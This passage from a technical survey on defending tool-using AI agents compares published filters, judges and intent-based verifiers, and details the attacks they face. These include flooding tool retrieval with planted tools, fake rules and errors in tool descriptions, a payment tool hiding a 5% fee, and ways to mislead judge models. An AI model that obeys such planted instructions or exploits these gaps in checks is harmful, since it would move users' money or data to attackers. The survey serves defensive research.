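That should have stopped most of the planted tools. Across the ten tasks, the nearest legitimate tool had an average similarity of about 0.53, so a planted tool would typically have needed about 0.83 to outrank it. Jawad and Brunel selected planted tools using a threshold of only 0.70, yet these tools still filled the whole list for 56.2% of queries, possibly because the formula re-ranked only a small set of retrieved tools, from which the planted tools had already displaced the legitimate ones. Jawad and Brunel report that variety ranking drew on 50 tools, but they give no number for reputation ranking.

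The test also assumed that the operator already knew which publishers deserved a low reputation. The lead a hostile tool needs is $\frac{3}{7}$ of the difference between the two reputations. An attacker who builds a reputation of 0.8 needs a lead of only about 0.09, and one who takes over a publisher with a reputation of 1 needs no lead. An honest newcomer with a reputation of 0.3 faces the same handicap as the attacker in the test. Giving reputation more weight would make attacks harder, but also make it harder for good new tools to enter the list.

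### When the whole list is suspect

If hostile tools fill the entire retrieved list, even a check that detects all of them can only leave the list empty, because it can't add tools that the retriever left out. The operator can then retrieve more tools, search a separate library of vetted tools, or return no tool.

**Retrieving more tools.** Retrieving a larger set means an attacker has to plant more tools, but the extra descriptions cost almost nothing. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, the attacker needed 311 planted tools to fill ten places as often as 145 filled five. Generating 10,000 candidate descriptions for a benchmark with a language model cost only about $0.25.

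The larger set also needs a good filter. Without one, showing the selector ten tools instead of five only reduced the success rate of the 145-tool attack from 92% to 80%. A publisher cap can't help if the attacker's tools have already filled the larger set. An operator who controls the retriever can prevent one account from filling the set by applying the cap during the search, so that the retriever accepts at most two tools from each publisher as it collects candidates.

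The agent can instead search a separate library whose publishers and tools the operator has approved, so a flood of entries in an open catalogue has no effect on it. A smaller library will lack tools for some requests, and it also needs upkeep. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote MCP servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks, so a library that nobody maintains will soon contain many tools that no longer work.

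Vetting publishers doesn't make the retriever more secure. Jawad and Brunel point out that a verified publisher can write descriptions that match popular requests as easily as an anonymous one. An attacker could therefore use a stolen account to flood a vetted library too, unless the library limits how many tools each publisher can add or place in a list. Jawad and Brunel did not test the attack on vetted catalogues.

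Returning an empty list prevents the agent from running a planted tool, but the user's task still fails. If the attacker only wanted to block a competitor's tool, the attack has succeeded. Jawad and Brunel count a trial as a failed attack when the selector picks no tool, so their success rates understate how many users the attack affects.

The verification layer has to make this decision itself, because selectors rarely return no tool. It also has to give the agent the reason the list is empty. Otherwise, the agent may treat the result as an ordinary failed search, reword its query and search the same flooded catalogue again. If the task is a payment, asking the user which provider to use is usually better than trying again. A second search with a publisher cap may be worth the risk for a weather forecast, where a wrong tool would do little damage if it received no private data.

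## Limiting which tools the model sees at each step

A tool can pass every check on its code, description and publisher and still be unnecessary for the task. An agent asked to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. As Iyer and Babu point out, if those tools are available while the agent reads an attacker's email, the user's safety depends on the model refusing to follow instructions in that email.

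The principle of least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its current task requires. For an agent, this means hiding the tools it doesn't need. The model then can't pick them from its list, and their descriptions can't influence how it uses other tools. The program running the agent must also refuse calls to hidden tools, because the model can still call one by a name it remembers or guesses. Hiding tools doesn't restrict a visible tool's arguments or the data it returns, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats as separate levels of least privilege.

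Most tests of this approach use AgentDojo, where the usual attack hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. The tools are not malicious. The benchmark has no retriever, so the methods below start from all the tools in an area. With a large tool library, they would start from the list of candidates that a retriever returns.

### A list fixed by the first request

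*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest version, called Tool-Filter. Before the model reads any emails, web pages or other outside data, it uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to list the tools it will need. It can use only those tools for the rest of the task, so instructions hidden in an email can't add another one.

With GPT-4o, Tool-Filter lowered the attack success rate from 47.7% without a defence to 7.5%. This rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The filter works well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker usually wants to send or change something.

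Debenedetti and colleagues also describe where limiting the tools fails. In 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. The model can't list every tool in advance if the result of one call determines what it has to do next. In a long session with several tasks, a planted instruction could stay in the agent's context until a later task makes available the tool that the attack needs.

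Later studies disagree about how much the filter reduces usefulness. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) recalculated the results from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 of the 97 tasks. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reran the filter to compare it with its own system. *Tool-Guard* (Shi and colleagues) tried a similar filter against cross-tool poisoning. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used SIREN, a benchmark that expands AgentDojo to 496 overlapping tools and adds random tool failures.

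| Study | Model | Benign utility without filter | With filter | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 67.1% | 69.7% | 45.7% | 6.5% |
| Betser and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 71.1% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 4.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.4% | 69.1% | 42.3% | 10.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 79.59% | 45.92% | 73.8% | 20.1% |
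| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% | 49.0% | 58.9% | 18.6% |

On AgentDojo, the filter's effect on ordinary tasks ranged from a small gain to a loss of about nine percentage points. On SIREN, Qwen3-max failed more than 40% of the tasks it could complete without the filter. A fixed list probably works less well on SIREN because the model has to choose among many similar tools in advance and can't switch to one outside the list when its first choice fails. The study didn't test these two causes separately.

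The attack success rates on SIREN also look better than they should. Lin and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the agent does what the user asked and avoids the attacker's goal. With Tool-Filter, Qwen3-max did both in 5.1% of trials with hostile tools, down from 16.0% with no defence. The attack succeeded in another 20.1%. In the remaining three quarters, both the attack and the user's task failed.

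A plan made in advance can be incomplete even when nothing goes wrong. Shavit had GPT-5.2 list the tools for each AgentDojo task, and it listed an average of 4.1. In about 15% of ordinary tasks, an unrestricted agent used at least one tool that wasn't on the list. The agent may not have needed all of those tools, since Tool-Filter didn't reduce utility in Shavit's comparison.

Hiding tools also gives only partial protection against hostile descriptions, because the model has to read every description to decide which tools to hide, and a hostile one can influence that decision. In *Les Dissonances* (2025), the filter removed many hostile tools, but the wording of a tool's description could cause the filter to keep it. The filter also removed some legitimate tools, such as a web search tool when the user asked for stock prices.

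### A new list at every step

AgenTRIM, a system from Betser and colleagues at Fujitsu, changes which tools the model sees as the task proceeds. It first builds a verified inventory of the agent's tools. A program searches the agent's code for possible tools, and a language model writes a request designed to trigger each one. The system then runs the agent on these requests and keeps only the tools that the agent calls. A further search looks for tools that the code analysis missed, such as those an outside server provides.

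In tests on 500 agents, each with a random selection from 20 tools, the inventory contained 99.7% of the real tools and no invented ones. Without the trial runs, the code search listed about 3.5 invented tools for every real one.

A language model also writes a new description for each tool from its observed inputs and outputs. In Betser and colleagues' tests, this removed the instructions that attackers had planted in the descriptions of mathematical tools, and the attack success rate fell to zero. However, the method wouldn't expose the hostile Gmail tool if the tool's output mentioned only the message the user wanted to send.

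Finally, a language model labels every tool as high-risk or low-risk. By default, tools that can change something outside the agent are high-risk, and tools that only read or retrieve data are low-risk. An operator can change these definitions.

At step $k$ of a task, the model proposes one or more tool calls. Let $S_k$ be the set of tools it proposes, $\mathcal{T}_L$ all the low-risk tools and $\mathcal{T}_H$ all the high-risk ones. AgenTRIM's rule for the visible set $\mathcal{T}_k$ simplifies to

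$$\mathcal{T}_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if every tool in } S_k \text{ is in } \mathcal{T}_H,\\ \mathcal{T}_L & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the proposal contains any low-risk tool, the agent gets all the low-risk tools and none of the high-risk ones. If it contains only high-risk tools, the agent gets exactly those. In the bank example, the three tools that only read account data would be low-risk and the other three high-risk.

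| Proposed tools | Visible tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| balance_lookup | balance_lookup, list_transactions, rewards_info | The agent can look up the balance but can't pay it |
| balance_lookup and pay_balance | balance_lookup, list_transactions, rewards_info | The payment has to wait for a later step |
| pay_balance | pay_balance | The payment goes to a further check |

Under this rule, the agent can get pay_balance by proposing it, so the tool is still available when a customer wants to pay, unlike with the risk penalty in re-ranking.

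The further check is a judge, a language model that approves or rejects every high-risk call. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and a short report on the state of the task. Another model call updates the report after each step, using the user's request, the calls so far and their results. The prompt for this update includes an instruction to leave out suspicious commands in tool outputs. If the judge rejects a call, the program doesn't run it and records the rejection so that the agent won't keep trying it.

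On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgenTRIM did better than Tool-Filter on all three main measures, averaged over five runs. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task without harmful side effects.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Tool-Filter | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
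| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The higher benign utility probably comes from AgenTRIM's status report, which reminds the agent what it still has to do, rather than from hiding tools. Removing the report lowered utility significantly. Simply repeating the user's request after each tool call, which is a similar reminder, raised utility to 78.5%.

The results also varied by area. In banking, attacks succeeded in 0.9% of runs with AgenTRIM and 11.4% with Tool-Filter. Many banking tasks need a payment tool, which Tool-Filter leaves available for the whole task, while AgenTRIM checks each payment. But in tasks based on the messaging service Slack, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of runs with AgenTRIM and 4.0% with Tool-Filter.

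Most of AgenTRIM's failures on Slack came from one attack, which told the agent to visit a certain website. The tool for opening web pages only retrieves data, so it was labeled low-risk and the judge never checked it. The attack worked in about half of the 21 tasks where the team tried it, and these cases made up most of the successful attacks on the whole benchmark. Opening a web page can leak private data, because the address can contain it. Shavit found the same problem in a separate system that checks tool calls. Exempting tools that read the user's own data from checks did not increase harmful actions, but also exempting the web page tool raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.8%.

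An operator could label the web page tool high-risk, but the judge would then have to approve every page the agent opens. Betser and colleagues found that labelling all tools high-risk substantially reduced utility, while labelling them all low-risk made attacks succeed much more often. Attack success rates also provide little information about low-risk tools that no test attack tries to misuse. *Ajar* (2026) proposes measuring how much unnecessary access a defence leaves open, alongside attack success and utility.

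The extra model calls roughly double the cost of running the agent. Betser and colleagues report a running time of about 1.85 times the baseline, although their measurements of 4.92 seconds per task without AgenTRIM and 8.84 seconds with it give a ratio of 1.8.

Newer models may gain less from this protection. In a pilot by Shavit, GPT-5.2 received planted instructions in all 20 runs without a defence and never followed them. The pilot covered only ten tasks and one type of attack, and its result is consistent with the model following such instructions up to about 14% of the time. For a model this resistant, a filter would offer little measurable protection against the standard AgentDojo attack but would still take extra time.

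### When the proposal is misled

AgenTRIM chooses which tools to make visible based on what the model proposes, and an attacker may be able to influence that proposal. Suppose the bank's agent reads a list of transactions, and one payment reference contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. If the agent also has a transfer tool and the model proposes only that tool, the rule makes it visible because the proposal contains only a high-risk tool.

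AgenTRIM runs a high-risk call only if the tool is visible and the judge approves. Here the misled model's proposal already meets the visibility condition, so only the judge can stop the transfer. Adding a low-risk tool to the proposal would only delay the transfer, since the model could propose it alone at the next step.

The filter still stops a planted instruction from triggering an immediate payment while the agent is using low-risk tools. The model has to make a new proposal first, and the status report gives it a fresh account of what the user wants. But the judge relies on the same report, and the model that writes the report has to read the tool outputs. If that model mistakes the attacker's instruction for part of the user's task, the payment will look legitimate to the judge.

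Attacks succeeded more often when Betser and colleagues removed the judge, so the filter wasn't enough by itself. The low overall attack success rate suggests that the judge handles AgentDojo's standard attacks well, but those attacks weren't designed to deceive it.

Tool-Filter avoids this problem because it fixes the list before the agent reads any outside data. Iyer and Babu's gating system also avoids it, because a planner, not the agent, chooses the next tool, and the agent's proposal can't count as authorisation. AgenTRIM is easier to set up because it doesn't need a formal contract for every tool, but more of its security depends on a language model's judgement.

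### Separate lists instead of hidden tools

Tool-Guard is designed for cross-tool poisoning, in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another. It separates the misused tool from the description that may be influencing its use. Hiding the misused tool altogether would stop the attack, but the user may need it later.

The system keeps two lists, called Influenced and Others. At the start, every tool is in Others. Each step then works as follows:

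1. The program makes two planning calls to the model, one with each list. Both lists include an option meaning that no tool is suitable.
2. If only one call returns a tool, that becomes the candidate. If both do, the program picks one by a fixed rule or at random. If neither does, the task ends.
3. A language model checks whether the candidate fits the user's task and the steps completed so far. It also checks whether the arguments have a source, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result.
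4. If the call passes both checks, the program runs it. If not, the program moves the tool to the Influenced list and plans again, with at most three attempts at the same call.

In the earlier example, the account backup tool's description tells the agent to email the user's account details to an attacker. At first, the backup and email tools are in the same list, so the model may propose the email. The attacker's address appears in neither the user's request nor any tool result, so the call should fail the check on arguments. Tool-Guard then moves the email tool to the Influenced list. In the next round, the planning call that includes the email tool leaves out the backup tool's description, so nothing in that call tells the model to send the message. The agent can still email a receipt if the user later asks for one.

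Shi and colleagues ran their AgentDojo attacks with Tool-Guard, again counting any harmful action among the agent's steps as a success.

| Model | Attack success without → with Tool-Guard | Benign utility without → with | Utility under attack without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% → 1.0% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 59.8% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 78.4% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
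| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 0% | 60.8% → 62.9% | 27.8% → 37.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 67.0% |

Attack success clearly fell for the models that were vulnerable to begin with. Many of the differences in utility in the table could be due to chance, because when the team repeated the GPT-4o test five times with Tool-Guard, benign utility averaged 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. In further tests with GPT-4o-mini, attacks adapted to get past the checks succeeded in at most about 2% of tasks.

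Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on ordinary tasks. Each tool description appears in only one of the two planning lists, which limits the tokens added by planning twice. Running time rose to about 3.7 times the baseline because each step involves several model calls. An average Slack task took 25.0 seconds instead of 5.8. Running the two planning calls in parallel could save some of this time. Tool-Filter reduced token use by about 40% because the model no longer processed the hidden descriptions at every step.

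Longer tool lists slow Tool-Guard down, but not proportionally. Increasing the number of Slack tools from 11 to 33 raised the time per task from 25.0 to 30.6 seconds. A retriever that passes on only a few tools would keep the added time small.

The paper is inconsistent about how strictly Tool-Guard separates the lists. The main text describes two planning calls, but the prompt in the appendix puts both lists into one call and tells the model to choose from only one. With that prompt, the model would still read the poisoned description alongside the tool it targets, and the separation would depend on the model following instructions. Two calls would be safer for an operator building a similar system.

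### Why isolating a tool works better than hiding it

Shi and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of Tool-Guard with GPT-4o. One kept the checks but didn't separate the tools. The other used "masking", hiding a tool from the model after the tool failed a check.

| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and separate lists | 72.16% | 58.76% | 2.06% |
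| Checks and masking | 62.89% | 41.23% | 3.09% |
| Checks only | 55.67% | 26.80% | 2.06% |

All three versions stopped nearly every attack, so the security comes mainly from the checks. Separating the tools lets the agent finish the user's task. With the checks alone, the poisoned description stays in the prompt and can lead the agent to repeat the same bad proposal until it runs out of attempts. Masking prevents this, but it also removes a legitimate tool when an attacker tries to misuse it. If the attacker targets the bank's payment tool while the customer is paying a bill, masking blocks both payments.

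Isolation also means that mistakes by the checks do less harm. Under masking, a false alarm can remove a tool the task needs even when there is no attack, which would explain why benign utility fell from 72.16% to 62.89%. With separate lists, the same false alarm only moves the tool, and the agent can propose it again. The size of the benefit is uncertain because 72.16% is above Tool-Guard's five-run average of 69.1%, and measured against that average the gap is about six points instead of nine. The gap in utility under attack is larger, about 14 points even against the five-run average of 54.9%.

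Separate lists can't help when a legitimate call keeps failing the checks. In one failed GPT-4o task, the agent had to summarise an article that a colleague had posted on Slack and send the summary to someone else. The attacker's goal in the Slack tasks was to post messages to a leak channel, and the team thinks the checking model couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Another failed task was to find and delete the largest file in the user's cloud drive.

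## Checking the chosen tool against the user's request

AgenTRIM's judge and Tool-Guard's checks both use material that an attacker may have written, such as earlier tool results. The user's request is more reliable because the attacker did not write it. A verification layer can determine what the request permits before any model reads a tool description or output, and then check every proposed call against those permissions.

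In Lin and colleagues' VIGIL defence, the planning model reads only the request at this first stage. The planners in *PlanGuard* (2026) and in Shavit's audit also read the tool definitions, so they can name the expected tools, but a hostile description can influence the plan. Shavit's audit assumes that the tool catalogue is trustworthy.

### How VIGIL approves a call

VIGIL gives language models separate prompts for the main stages:

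1. From the request $q$ alone, a model writes an outline of the task and a set of constraints $\mathcal{C}$. Each step in the outline covers one action and lists the kinds of operation it allows and forbids, such as reading, deleting, sending messages or moving money.
2. A second model rewrites tool descriptions and outputs in neutral language. It deletes any sentence that gives an order, claims urgency, reports an error or suggests a value for a parameter.
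3. A third model proposes calls for the current step without running them. If several tools could do the job, it proposes all of them. It also records each call's type of operation and the source of its inputs.
4. A verifier tests the proposals and picks one of those that pass.
5. If a proposal fails, the agent backtracks and tries another. VIGIL stores the routes that pass so that it can reuse them.

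The verifier applies two tests to a proposed sequence of calls $\tau$, whose recorded details are $M_\tau$:

$$V(\tau,\mathcal{C},q) = V_{\text{compliance}}(M_\tau,\mathcal{C}) \wedge V_{\text{entailment}}(\tau,q)$$

A proposal passes only if its calls respect the constraints and are a necessary step towards what the user asked for.

When the bank's customer asks, "What do I owe on my card?", the constraints would allow reading data but not moving money, so pay_balance would fail the first test. The tool list_transactions only reads data, so it would pass that test but probably fail the second. If the customer asks to pay, the outline includes a payment and pay_balance can pass.

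Several tools may pass both tests. The verifier's prompt then gives it these rules, in order of priority:

- The tool's output must do what the step requires.
- A simple tool is better than one that combines several functions.
- The tool should have no side effects beyond the step.
- Specific arguments are better than wildcards.
- A standard-looking tool is better than one with a word such as "pro", "smart" or "instant" in its name.

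The second and third rules also limit operational risk, because they favour the tool that can do the least. An attacker can easily evade the last rule by choosing a plain name or adding the word "official".

Neutral rewriting would also remove advice from an honest description, such as a suggestion to use read_text_file instead, because the rewriting rules treat such advice as an order.

### Results on SIREN

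Lin and colleagues built SIREN, a benchmark of 496 overlapping tools, to test VIGIL. It includes 959 attacks of five types that come through tools, and 949 attacks from AgentDojo that come through data such as emails. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without a defence and with VIGIL.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Cases | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit directive | Puts a fake system rule in a description | 174 | 88.51% → 16.09% | 64.94% → 22.99% |
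| Dependency trap | Claims that a hostile tool must run before or after another | 184 | 71.20% → 1.09% | 69.57% → 1.63% |
| Feature inducement | Advertises a faster or better tool | 179 | 65.36% → 24.02% | 54.19% → 37.99% |
| Runtime hijacking | Returns a fake emergency with orders | 272 | 75.37% → 0% | 56.62% → 0% |
| Error hijacking | Returns a fake error that dictates the next call | 150 | 67.33% → 3.33% | 48.67% → 2.67% |
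| All tool attacks | | 959 | 73.83% → 8.13% | 58.92% → 11.99% |
| Data attacks | Hides instructions in emails or web pages | 949 | 38.88% → 0.32% | 16.65% → 0.21% |

The overall figure for tool attacks is an average over cases, although the paper calls it a macro-average, which would be the plain average of the five rates. On Qwen3-max, 78 of the 959 attacks succeeded, or 8.13%, while the five rates average 8.9%.

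VIGIL almost eliminated attacks that try to trigger an unrelated action, such as transferring money when the user only asked for a balance. Explicit directives succeeded more often, probably because many of them change the arguments of a tool that the task needs. In one example, the user asks to pay a friend, but the payment tool's description includes an invented regulation and an instruction to pay an "audit vault" instead. Only the recipient changes, so the operation is still the kind the user requested.

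Stopping an attack often didn't save the user's task.

| Measure | Qwen3-max, without → with VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with VIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 79.59% → 74.49% | 65.31% → 40.82% |
| Utility under tool attacks | 15.95% → 27.53% | 12.93% → 18.46% |
| Utility under data attacks | 39.52% → 40.57% | 30.56% → 39.30% |

In about 64% of the tool-attack trials with VIGIL on Qwen3-max, the attack failed but so did the user's task, up from about 10% without VIGIL. Even so, VIGIL's utility under tool attacks was more than five times Tool-Filter's.

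When there is no attack, the number of tasks VIGIL loses depends heavily on the model. The benign rates are consistent with a set of 98 tasks, which would mean that VIGIL lost five tasks on Qwen3-max and 24 on Gemini. Lin and colleagues attribute Gemini's loss to a conservative verifier. With Gemini, Tool-Filter completed more ordinary tasks than VIGIL, although Lin and colleagues write that VIGIL still beat strict isolation methods by a wide margin.

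### What each part of VIGIL contributes

Lin and colleagues removed one component at a time. The full system's results match those for Qwen3-max.

| Version | Tool attacks succeeded | Utility under tool attacks | Data attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.13% | 27.53% | 0.32% |
| No verifier | 45.05% | 13.76% | 6.95% |
| No neutral rewriting | 24.19% | 18.56% | 12.33% |
| No constraints from the request | 15.33% | 21.58% | 3.16% |
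| One candidate plan instead of several | 8.45% | 9.07% | 0.53% |

The verifier matters most against hostile tools, and neutral rewriting against hostile data. Removing the constraints did less damage than removing either of these, perhaps because the verifier can still compare a call with the request itself. Generating several candidate plans hardly affects security, but without them the agent completes only a third as many tasks under attack, because it has no other plan to try when the verifier rejects its first.

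The extra planning and checking takes time, but over 100 consecutive tasks, the overhead per task became roughly constant as VIGIL reused approved routes, even with 3,074 tools. As with other stored results, an operator should tie these approvals to a hash of the tool's definition.

### When the hostile tool fits the task

Of the five attacks, feature inducement is the closest to ToolHijacker and ToolTweak, because it makes a tool attractive without giving the model an order. Against VIGIL, it succeeded in 43 of 179 cases (24.02%) on Qwen3-max and 68 of 179 (37.99%) on Gemini, more than half of the tool attacks that got past VIGIL on each model. Tool-Filter let through fewer, 22.35% on Qwen3-max and 22.91% on Gemini, but it also completed far fewer tasks. On Qwen3-max, VIGIL reduced utility under this attack from 25.70% to 21.79%.

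One of SIREN's hostile tools shows why these attacks are hard to stop. The user asks the agent to read an invoice, check that it is under $100 and pay it. The tool express_bill_pay is advertised as doing all this in one step. It does pay the bill, but its code first sends the attacker a hidden fee of 5%.

The tool can pass the first test because the request permits a payment, and the second because the user wants the bill paid. Neutral rewriting may remove the boast about speed, but it keeps the true statement that the tool reads and pays bills. The preference for simple tools could still protect the user, since separate tools for reading and paying would be enough, but that depends on the verifier's judgement.

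The check compares the request with what a tool appears to do, while the harm comes from what its code does. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, make this condition explicit. Their system turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted actions and their limits. Before each call, it estimates the effect $\hat e$ from the tool's metadata and other declared information. The certificate confines the call to the request only if it is no broader than the request and

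$$e_{\text{real}} \preceq \hat e,$$

which means that the real effect stays within the estimate. For express_bill_pay, the estimate is one payment to the biller and the real effect is two payments. Reading the request more carefully can't reveal the second one.

VIGIL may also do worse against an unfamiliar attacker than it did in these results, because Lin and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the defence. The verifier treats words such as "smart", "enhanced" and "auto" as warning signs, and SIREN's hostile tools include one advertised as "Smart Bill Pay" and another as an "enhanced" file reader. A plainly described tool would give the verifier fewer warning signs to detect. The hostile Gmail tool would probably pass both tests whenever a user asked to send an email.

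Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe the same difficulty for a coding agent that finds a malicious software package seemingly relevant to its task. They argue that signals inside the system may not be enough to decide whether to install it, and that the decision may require a person or a company policy.

### Constraints that name tools and arguments

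Shavit's audit uses narrower constraints than "may move money". GPT-5.2 reads the request and the tool catalogue once, then writes a plan that lists the permitted tools, any argument values that the request determines and any required order of steps. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan in a few microseconds.

Shavit replayed recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 76 AgentDojo tasks and added the constraints one at a time.

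| What the plan restricts | Attack success | Ordinary tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Restricting the order of steps stops few additional attacks and flags many more ordinary tasks. Argument limits often don't apply, since 61% of the steps in the plans left the arguments unconstrained. For example, a request to pay the bill in a certain file doesn't include the amount. The replay also assumes that an agent gives up on an attack after a blocked call, so more attacks might succeed against a live agent.

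*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested argument checks with a live model, GPT-4o-mini. The model proposed a call with a corrupted value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks. The system blocked all 17 and let 48 of 50 ordinary tasks run. However, the researchers supplied the correct reading of each request, so the test did not cover deriving it.

Google has built a related check for agentic browsing in Chrome. A separate model, isolated from untrusted web content, reviews the agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only metadata about the proposed action and can block the action if it doesn't match the user's goal.

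Argument checks can stop a legitimate payment tool from paying the wrong account, but they can't prevent express_bill_pay from taking its fee, because the fee doesn't appear in the arguments.

### Scoring the final call from the tool's history

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave well at first, so the agent comes to trust them, and do harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. Its defence, VISTA-Guard, checks whether the last call is safe given the tool's behaviour so far, but does not take the user's request as input.

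The agent first makes three trial calls to collect a normal response and look for inconsistencies. VISTA-Guard then summarises two things:

- The history includes counts of warnings, suspicious results and cases where the tool returned the wrong object.
- The final call includes the tool's name, its arguments, and counts of settings that do something consequential, disable a safeguard or keep one on.

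A language model trained on labelled examples reads this summary $x$ and assigns scores $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$ to the labels "high risk" and "low risk". The risk score is

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{high}}}}{e^{s_{\text{high}}} + e^{s_{\text{low}}}},$$

and the system rejects the call if $r(x)$ reaches a threshold set on the training data.

Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,970 episodes, TRUST-BENCH, which pairs malicious calls with similar safe ones. They combine the share of malicious calls accepted, $A$, and the share of safe calls rejected, $R$, both in per cent, into one score:

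$$G = \max(0,\ 100 - 2A - 1.5R)$$

A system that accepts everything or rejects everything gets zero.

| Method | Test | Malicious calls accepted | Safe calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | TRUST-BENCH | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard with Llama 3.1 8B | TRUST-BENCH | 4.6% | 18.8% | 62.6 |
| Word-frequency classifier, same input | TRUST-BENCH | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
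| GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge | TRUST-BENCH | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral 7B | Unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Unfamiliar tools | 1.6% | 31.0% | 50.3 |

History helps mainly by reducing the number of safe calls that are wrongly rejected. The Llama version rejected 89.0% of safe calls when it saw only the final call and 18.8% when it also had the history. On unfamiliar tools, even the best version rejected about one safe call in four and only narrowly beat the word-frequency classifier. The score of 84.2 is also uncertain, because scores ranged from 60.8 to 100 across five splits of the data.

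Part of the signal may come from how the team built the episodes. The summary includes a preliminary risk score that goes down when the tool has returned warnings or the wrong object. The team explains that malicious tools may suppress the normal variation that honest tools show, and in one pair of examples, the honest episode includes a dropped connection while the malicious one runs without errors. But another example treats repeated warnings as a reason to reject a call. An attacker could also lower the score by making the tool return a harmless warning.

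The malicious calls in TRUST-BENCH also differ from their safe counterparts in their arguments. In one pair, the malicious call exports data with cross-checking switched off, while the safe call leaves it on. The hostile Gmail tool needs no such setting and can behave normally in every trial, so neither its history nor the call would reveal that it is hostile.

### Requests too vague to check against

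Intent-based checks need a request specific enough to rule out some actions. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a policy system from Google, give "handle my inbox" as an example of a request that is too vague. Handling an inbox could include reading, replying, forwarding and deleting, so a policy derived from that request would have to allow all four. "Reply to Bob" is also too vague if the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, one of whom is an attacker.

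Other requests are clear but refer to instructions stored elsewhere, such as "complete the items on my TODO list". VIGIL fixes its constraints before the agent can read the list, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit tasks whose goals emerge from retrieved data. Sapien leaves part of its policy open and fills it in after the agent fetches the list. In one AgentDojo task, the list was in an email and required a reply. The task failed with a fixed set of tools that excluded sending email, while Sapien allowed the agent to email only the sender.

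Filling the gap requires letting outside text shape the policy. If the user writes "follow the instructions in this notice" and an attacker wrote the notice, the attacker can influence what the policy permits. Tiffany and colleagues count such cases as successful attacks. They also assume that the attacker fully controls the agent, so a policy blocks an attack only if it leaves no route to the attacker's goal. By this strict standard, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. On a benchmark where the attacks used tools the task needed, Sapien blocked 62.5% to 85%, while a plain list of allowed tools blocked 22.5% to 35%. These figures apply only when every tool behaves as documented.

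Standard tests may make fixed constraints look more practical than they are. Xiang and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy during the task. They also argue that some ambiguity will remain however good models become. For instance, which emails count as "urgent" depends on the user.

Zhu and Wang's system asks for clarification instead of guessing when it has low confidence in its reading of a request. It runs an action immediately only if confidence is high and the risk is low. It also splits compound requests. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the duplicates. The system issues a second certificate for deletion after the user picks a record.

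In tests with real models, Zhu and Wang's system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted between 9.1% and 27.3% of unsafe proposals as drafts, which a reviewer would then have to catch. A stricter version accepted none but was substantially less useful.

Agents rarely ask users for clarification on their own. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions for managing software systems and found that an unclear target was the main cause of actions on the wrong resource. Vague wording about the action did less harm if only one target was possible. How often an agent asked also depended on the program it ran in. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own program, which has a dedicated tool for asking, but in only 10.5% of runs in another program.

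## Combining the checks: order, cost and enforcement

No single check described so far stops both a careless payment and the hostile Gmail tool, so an operator has to combine several. Each check can run only once its inputs exist, and slow checks can't run on every request. These two constraints largely determine the order.

| When | What runs | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to the library | Text screening, code detectors, trial calls, risk labels, publisher checks | Admit, restrict or refuse the tool, and store the result with a hash |
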